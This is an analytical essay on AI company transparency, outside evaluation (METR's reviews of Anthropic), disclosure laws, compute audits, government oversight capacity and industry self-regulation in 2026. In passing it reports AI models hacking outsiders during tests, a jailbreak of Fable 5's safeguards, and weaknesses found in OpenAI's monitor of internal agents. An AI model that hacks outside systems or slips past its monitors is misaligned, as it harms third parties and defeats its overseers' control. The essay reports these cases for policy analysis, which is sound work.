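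METR's next review was about misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. As a suspicious reader might have assumed, the material missing from the public version was unflattering. It included examples that made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

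Anthropic does publish some unflattering material. Its August report disclosed that for eleven months, filters meant to stop people from getting help with biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access without these filters and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth break-in to the three that the company disclosed in July. Anthropic found it after preparing records for METR and noticing a set that its first search had missed. Outside review can therefore uncover problems that a company doesn't know about and so can't disclose voluntarily.

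#### The November redactions

In its largest review, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

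The public can't check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing research among the missing material.

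Redactions had mattered much less earlier in the year. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where METR noted it. That project studied the danger from AI agents inside the companies, not how quickly the companies were advancing. One would expect the heavier redactions in November whether Anthropic wanted to protect its lead or sincerely feared speeding up the race.

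Anthropic's wording of one finding is harder to defend on either ground. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to two, and a rival would have learned almost nothing from the franker version.

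The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

METR's independence has limits too. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, but it needs the company's permission to return, and it acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. As a result, no one outside the company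 has yet confirmed its 6% figure for safety.

#### A parliamentary committee asks for the report

In late November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the information was commercially sensitive and repeating that it could help other developers go faster. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off" that the company continues to assess.

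The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that reasons against publishing a document don't justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. This is a good reply to the argument about rivals if the committee can keep the report secret. Members of Parliament can reveal what they like in the chamber without legal consequences, so Anthropic would have to rely on their discretion. The company has also been selective with other British bodies. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September the company declined to submit its latest model to a government AI safety institute for testing.

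### What Anthropic tells investors

Investors have a stronger legal claim to information than legislators who write letters. If an American company's S-1 contains a material falsehood or misleading omission, people who bought the shares can sue without having to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

Anthropic amended its S-1 on 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading. In the amended filing, it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgement on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In August, the public had read that the speed-up was below two. METR published its reviews five days before the amendment, but we can't tell whether the reviews, the lawyers or new internal evidence prompted the November statement.

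The same liability also leads companies to write long disclosures that contain little information. A company that mentions a danger is harder to sue over it later, and it has nothing to lose by including dangers it considers remote. Anthropic's filing therefore lists human extinction among its risk factors without giving investors a usable probability. Investors need to know which dangers the company's own staff worry about, and that is hard to learn from a list designed to leave nothing out.

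An S-1, the form a company files before selling shares to the public in the US, only has to cover risks to investors, so it may leave out a flaw that mostly endangers other people. A developer whose shares aren't publicly traded, such as OpenAI, has no S-1 for anyone to read.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

When a company stays silent, often only its employees know what it left out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

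The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalls being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, but says talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A laboratory that works on dangerous technology needs rules about who may send what to outsiders, and a safety researcher can break them. A company can also enforce a vague rule only against people who embarrass it. To decide between these possibilities, an outsider would need the messages, the policy, and a record of how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar material, none of which is public.

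METR still published criticism after the dismissals. On 22 October it reported that a three-week exercise with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its live systems, and that METR has not verified this. Any damage from the dismissals is more likely to show up later. An employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions but volunteer nothing more, and the evaluator will not know what else to ask.

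California law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients. An employee who notices a problem during a METR review may therefore be safer reporting it to the attorney general than to METR.

### What disclosure laws require

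That protection is part of SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply.

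| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code and AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who gets the fullest information | the state, through confidential summaries of risks from internal use | the state | the EU's AI Office, through full model reports |
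| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For Anthropic, with annual revenue of $65 billion, a $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of revenue would be roughly $2 billion. The American laws probably work more through embarrassment and possible lawsuits over false statements than through fines.

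New York's law became much weaker before it took effect and is now mostly a disclosure requirement. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The governor signed it that December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the fines and bring the text close to California's.

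Companies have responded to these deadlines. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, but that some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. A law that penalises companies for breaking their commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticised Anthropic for writing a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" that put no binding limits on how the company uses its models internally. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

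SB 53 lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can at least tell that something was withheld, which buyers in Dye's model cannot.

#### Grades in restaurant windows

The most famous evidence that mandatory disclosure changes firms' behavior comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their hygiene inspection in the window. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants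 couldn't explain the whole fall, so restaurants had apparently become cleaner.

The health result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades began. Illness then also fell in neighbouring counties, which had not changed their grading. The higher inspection scores are also ambiguous, because an inspector may be reluctant to give a restaurant 89 points when 90 earns an A.

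Even if the original findings were right, restaurant grades had advantages that disclosures under SB 53 lack. A government inspector visited the kitchen and gave it a single letter grade, which customers read just before eating there. Under SB 53, a company describes its own safety practices in a long document that few customers will open. These documents are probably more useful when read by journalists, rival developers, insurers and officials, who can compare one company's account with another's.

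### Auditing what the chips do

A report on computing use would be closer to a hygiene grade, because it would be a few numbers that someone else can check. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, mentioned in the previous section, a developer would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish each category's share of computing use, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would then verify the figures.

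In an invented example of such a report, about two-thirds of the computing power goes to making models more capable, 19% to customers, 4% to filters against misuse and 4% to research that does not improve capabilities. Another 7% is idle. The company would also describe about 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their computing use, from the research it labels as unrelated to capabilities. If 10% of the computing for that research actually went to capability work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Both figures assume the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

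Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. A developer might run experiments on someone else's chips, or fool its own executives along with the auditor. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error around 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, an audit could easily confirm that a company had cut capability research from two-thirds to a fifth, but not that it had doubled safety research from 4% to 8%.

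Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the framework that SB 53 requires and later moving the numbers into financial disclosures, where a false figure would be far more expensive. They also argue that verified figures would let competitors trust a company that claims to be slowing down. This would address the problem in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where firms that can't observe each other struggle to sustain restraint. Dean and Larsen published quickly and say they have little confidence in any single detail.

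### Which secrets are worth keeping

Some secrecy protects the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Publishing a list of them before software companies had fixed them would have helped criminals. Publishing the details of a test that shows how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon would also help people who want to make one, and a description of an AI laboratory's defences against theft would help thieves most. These dangers justify delaying or summarising a disclosure, but a company can still reveal that it ran a test, how worried the result made it and what it did next.

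Withholding information that would help rivals can also protect the public. In most race models, society benefits when developers slow down, so a method that speeds up research is one of the few commercial secrets whose publication could endanger everyone. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the November redactions partly on this ground, according to Brinsa. But a purely selfish firm would also guard these methods most closely, so we cannot infer Anthropic's motives from the redactions.

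We can separate information about how a company advances from information about how fast it does. A rival could copy the methods, while knowing the speed mainly helps governments and competitors decide how to respond, although it may also frighten a competitor into hurrying. METR's report broadly follows this distinction by giving the overall speed and withholding the techniques, but Anthropic also removed intermediate measurements that readers would need to judge whether the overall figure is right.

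None of these arguments explains well why Anthropic dropped the check on its computing. The company had already published its own estimate of the share of computing used for safety, and METR's staff had seen much more sensitive data. Perhaps sorting the computing jobs would have taken more time than either side could spare. To check the rest of the withheld evidence, the House of Commons committee could choose its own expert to read the full report at Anthropic's offices. The expert would state only whether the hidden parts support METR's conclusions, which would tell rivals almost nothing.

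## Whether firms gain from capable government oversight

A parliamentary committee can borrow an expert to read a single report, but overseeing frontier AI all year takes permanent staff who can test models, legal powers to demand information, and enough influence that ministers listen to what the staff find. Even a company that cared only about profit would have reasons to want a government that understands AI.

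### What an expert government can offer a company

A regulator that understands a flaw in a model can ask the developer to fix it, while one that doesn't may see no option but to take the whole model off the market. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that a government without enough regulatory capacity may react too harshly once AI alarms it, or may regulate so incompetently that it hurts the industry without helping the public. They want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but to spend almost without limit on staff, information and flexible legal powers, because these take years to build. The argument should persuade a company that expects regulation sooner or later, but a company that expects to escape regulation would gain much less from capable oversight.

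Common rules also bind a firm's rivals. In the two-firm race described earlier, each firm's payoff rises by about a third when a rule holds both to a slower pace, but enforcing the rule requires someone who can detect violations.

Trusted tests can reassure buyers too. Suppose a bank would pay $50 million a year for an AI agent it knew to be safe, but only $30 million for one that might leak its records. If the bank trusted a safety certificate, earning one would be worth up to $20 million a year to a careful developer. Buyers may trust a government tester more than one the developer hired if the government tester takes no money from developers and can consult the state's weapons experts.

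Governments can also help AI companies protect their model weights from theft. In the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, rated security on a scale from level 1, which stops random attacks, to level 5, which stops the most capable states when they badly want something. He guessed that most developers were between levels 2 and 3, and that their own incentives might take them to level 3 or perhaps 4. Level 5 could take five years of research and about a third of a company's budget, so a company that paid for it alone would fall behind its rivals. The ratings are old, but the incentive problem doesn't depend on them. A state can share intelligence about thieves' methods and threaten to retaliate, which no company can do. State help doesn't guarantee security, since Chinese hackers stole many of the plans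 for America's F-35 fighter.

### Why a company may still hold back

All developers benefit from a well-run testing agency, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Suppose such an agency would cost $100 million a year and save each of four developers $40 million a year in costs from clumsy interventions. No developer would pay for the agency alone, but taxpayers would fund it, so a developer would only have to pay for lobbying. If a $2 million campaign raises the chance that Congress will fund the agency by ten percentage points, one company's expected savings are $4 million in the first year. The temptation to let others do the work can explain why companies campaign less than the industry's interest would justify, but not why a company would resist the agency.

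Companies may resist oversight because a rule can favour a competitor. For example, a requirement to monitor users after release is easy for OpenAI to meet but nearly impossible for a developer that publishes its model weights, such as Moonshot.

A capable regulator can also justifiably block a company. In an invented example, a mistaken withdrawal costs a company $500 million, and a justified block costs it $2 billion because the block lasts longer.

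| | Weak agency | Capable agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of a mistaken withdrawal | 20% | 5% |
| Yearly chance of a justified block | 2% | 10% |
| Expected yearly cost to the company | $140 million | $225 million |

In the table, the capable agency intervenes less often but costs the company $85 million a year more. The table omits the cost of dangerous models that the weak agency misses. Suppose the company has a dangerous model ready in 10% of years, and releasing it would cost the company $3 billion in lawsuits and lost customers. If the weak agency misses such a model in 8% of all years, the company's expected annual cost under that agency rises by $240 million to $380 million, and the company is better off with the capable agency.

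A company that always knew which of its models were dangerous would hold them back itself and gain nothing from a regulator stopping it. Expert oversight therefore most benefits a company that misjudges risk, as OpenAI seems to have done before the Hugging Face incident. But a company that underestimates its risks will also underestimate how much it gains from a regulator that catches them.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

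On 12 June 2026, less than two months after Winter and Bullock published their warning, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone.

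The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the government's concern as a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government did not publish the order. In a 30 June notice quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls and that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day.

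If the order cost Anthropic a tenth of its sales for 18 days, at the revenue rate it reported for the end of July, the company lost about $320 million. The real loss could be much smaller, because many customers could switch to Anthropic's older models, or much larger, because the company may also have lost future business.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger. A jailbreak report from Amazon apparently triggered it. A government with a good testing process could have checked how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do with other models, then asked Anthropic to fix that one safeguard.

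But the Commerce Department already had people who could make this comparison. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, and seems to have tested this one days before the order. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

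Republican senator Ted Budd objected to the publication ban in a letter to two White House officials (Budd, 2026). He wrote that open findings help the whole research community, and asked them to let CAISI work alongside the National Security Agency (NSA). An executive order of 2 June had given the NSA, the Treasury and the government's cybersecurity agency the job of building a classified process for testing AI's cyber skills. More experts at CAISI would probably not have prevented the June order, because nobody was required to listen to them. A law requiring officials to obtain and answer an expert assessment before blocking a model would have had a better chance of preventing it.

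#### Would more capacity mean more intervention?

The American government also intervened in OpenAI's business despite its weak capacity for oversight. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August, the administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier models and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Avoiding intervention altogether is no longer a realistic option, so a developer deciding how much oversight to support should compare expert intervention with improvised intervention.

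Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. Developers can fix flaws found this way without withdrawing a model. However, the institute has no power to block releases, so we can't infer from its record how often an equally skilled agency with that power would block them.

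A capable agency would find more flaws and so have more reasons to act. It would also have more ways to act, such as asking for a repair or a week's delay. It would probably intervene more often, but each intervention would burden the company less unless the model was really dangerous. Companies that say they welcome this kind of testing don't always seek it out. Anthropic, for example, declined to submit a model to the British institute in September.

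#### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Expertise would probably have done less to prevent Anthropic's other large conflict with the government. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September.

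The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should decide how the military uses AI, and a Pentagon with twice as many AI specialists might still want to decide for itself. It might worry more about a supplier's influence, because specialists know how much a developer can change a model through training. Companies in Anthropic's position need legal limits on the government as well as experts inside it. After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in statute,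 according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Lobbying money and testing budgets

Companies' spending on lobbying in Washington gives some indication of how much influence they want, but less of what they want it for. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, from the Norwegian outlet Digi.no, gives federal lobbying totals for four companies in the first half of 2026. The figure for Meta is calculated from the second-quarter amount and percentage change in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). The amounts for the two testing bodies come from Transformer's estimates.

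| Organisation | Period | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta, lobbying | first half of 2026 | about $13 million |
| Google, lobbying | first half of 2026 | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft, lobbying | first half of 2026 | about $5 million |
| Anthropic, lobbying | first half of 2026 | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI, lobbying | first half of 2026 | $2.2 million |
| CAISI, total funding | all of 2026 | about $15 million |
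| UK AI Security Institute, total funding | one year | just under $90 million |

The five companies spent about $30 million on lobbying in six months, twice CAISI's funding for the year. Much of that lobbying had nothing to do with safety. Stan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. Meta has many other interests to protect. The totals also don't show which side each company took.

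Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

A much stronger testing agency would be cheap by the industry's standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI that would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run, after a setup cost of $155 million to $275 million. At its July revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $100 million in less than 14 hours. In June, a House committee voted unanimously to establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's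 sponsor, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Developers could make CAISI's budget a priority when they lobby Congress. This would be one of the cheapest ways for a company that sincerely wanted expert oversight to support it. Developers should not fund CAISI directly, because an agency that relied on their gifts might hesitate to criticise them.

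#### Money for elections

Campaign money reveals more about companies' positions. AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the November midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That total equals 12 years of CAISI's current funding. Most of the groups are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

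The donors disagree about regulation. Super PACs backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent money to block state AI rules, according to Stan (2026) in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports regulation. In a New York primary, groups affiliated with Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act, while the OpenAI-linked Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost, according to Earle (2026) in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*.

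Anthropic's $40 million in donations show that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Donations of that size are also more convincing than a speech.

Earle reports that some lawmakers complain the company is using safety concerns to shut out competitors. OpenAI's position is harder to infer from its spending, because an opponent of state rules may want a single federal rule or no rule at all.

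### Positions on the bills in Congress

Three major federal proposals were under consideration by 4 December 2026, and none had become law. The table summarizes them using Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It also includes a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress and that leaked in the autumn, based on Mowshowitz's description.

| Proposal | Main feature | Power to block a model | Stronger state laws |
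| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | a federal regulator and model evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | yes | stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | approval before the release of an advanced model | yes | stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on the speed of progress | yes | stay in force |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | a variation on the FRONTIER Act | yes, but only above a very high bar | largely give way to federal rules |

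Mowshowitz judged the leaked draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than passing no law, because it would have displaced so much state law. Nathan Calvin, the advocate who had criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, objected that the wording seemed to stop states from blocking dangerous models and to make it extremely hard for the federal government to do so.

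Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could have handled the draft better, but pointed out that it had supported California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. At the end of November, he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace frontier AI development. These principles are closest to the SAFE AI Act. Whether Anthropic lobbies for that bill, including its liability rules, will be better evidence of its intentions than the essay.

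The leaked draft may set a high bar for blocking a model because a company that lost two models to an unexplained order in June would want protection from arbitrary decisions. But the high bar would also protect the company from well-founded decisions, and that may be a motive too. Anthropic could show that it wants protection only from arbitrary decisions by accepting a lower bar, provided that independent experts had to justify each order and a court could review it within days.

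Lawmakers also need their own experts to judge what companies tell them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, and later walked the letter back. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on such questions.

### The industry's plan to regulate itself

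Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). The idea dates from 14 July, when Hassabis proposed an American-led body modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026).

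Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted the government to take part. 李 (2026) reports in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint body, but the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. Their initial request counts in their favour, because companies that only wanted to avoid oversight would not have begun by asking for it. The episode also shows that firms with different business models can stop a rule that others want.

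SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, turn companies' voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for auditors. Its planners have not yet decided whether it should test models itself, which might duplicate CAISI's work.

The comparison with FINRA omits the legal backing that gives FINRA its power. American law requires most stockbrokers to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. If FINRA expels a broker, that broker can no longer do business with the public. SAFA's planners haven't settled how membership will work, and without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked SAFA's findings could leave and keep selling its models.

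Self-regulation without penalties has a poor record. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme did not require outside inspections or punish members that ignored the code.

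### Why INPO worked

The best precedent for SAFA is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American nuclear operators founded it in December 1979, nine months after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its inspectors, together with engineers borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade.

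In *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees (1994) explains that nuclear operators had a motive to help each other because another serious accident at any plant could have led the public to demand the closure of all of them. They also had little to lose. Most were regional monopolies, so a company that taught another how to avoid a pump failure did not lose customers to it.

The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement electricity. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of claims from the public that exceed a plant's own insurance. After an accident, every operator can owe up to roughly $160 million for each reactor it runs, so each has a reason to want strict inspections of the others.

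Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government's help to get plant owners to take its criticism seriously. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top executives soon left.

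American reactors became more reliable over the next two decades. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to less than one by 2000. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Neither body prevented a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's steel lid.

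#### How AI differs from nuclear power

A failure at one frontier developer only partly harms the others. Business spending on AI reached a new peak three months after the Hugging Face incident, so customers did not punish the whole industry. A catastrophe would change that, but fear of one affects daily decisions less than a meltdown that has already happened.

AI developers also compete for the same customers, and one that gives a frank account of a safety failure may reveal to rivals how it trains its models. In 2011, the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies guard their technology from competitors more closely than nuclear operators do.

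AI has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer, although developers could create one. If each of four developers promised $5 billion towards claims against any of them, the pool could pay for a $20 billion accident, and each member would want to know how careful the others were. Such a pool might also solve some of the problems developers have had finding insurance, but it would still be far too small to cover a catastrophe.

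The regulator is the easiest missing piece to supply, since all three bills in Congress would create one. Knowledge is harder to supply, because nobody has long experience of keeping a very capable AI system under control. INPO could recruit people who had run reactors for decades, many in the navy, and who knew what a well-run control room looked like. SAFA could still do useful work soon where good practice is fairly clear, such as reporting incidents and isolating dangerous tests from the internet, but it has a much weaker basis for certifying that a frontier model is safe.

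INPO also keeps its grades from the public. If SAFA copied that, it could improve safety while adding little to transparency, and outsiders would again have to trust that it was doing its job.

### The danger of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal result, because a few companies with a lot at stake will organise to shape a rule, while millions of consumers who each lose a little will not. On this view, a company that asks for regulation often wants protection from competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, applied the argument to AI when he told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

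Fixed compliance costs are the simplest way regulation can favor large firms over startups. If complying with a rule costs $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue but 20% of revenue for a startup with $100 million in annual sales. SB 53 limits this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A company that supports such an exemption is probably not trying to keep startups out, although it may still hope to burden large rivals.

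SAFA raises the concern more sharply because its founders would define what counts as a frontier model. Its planners don't expect to include Meta or most open-source developers at first, but could add them once their models are capable enough. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that it will become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers without a say in the standards.

The small number of experts adds to the risk. Paul Christiano, whom Transformer identifies as CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. 李 reports that he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and is a possible scientific adviser to SAFA. None of this suggests bad faith, and people who have built frontier models are best able to test them. But if the same few people advise the companies, the industry body and the government, all three could miss an error that those people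 share.

The risk of capture is a good reason to design an agency carefully, but keeping the agency weak is a poor safeguard, because an agency without its own experts has to rely on the companies' experts. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and its own staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Improvised decisions also leave a lot of room for private influence, as with the June order on Fable and Mythos, when business leaders were among those competing for the president's attention.

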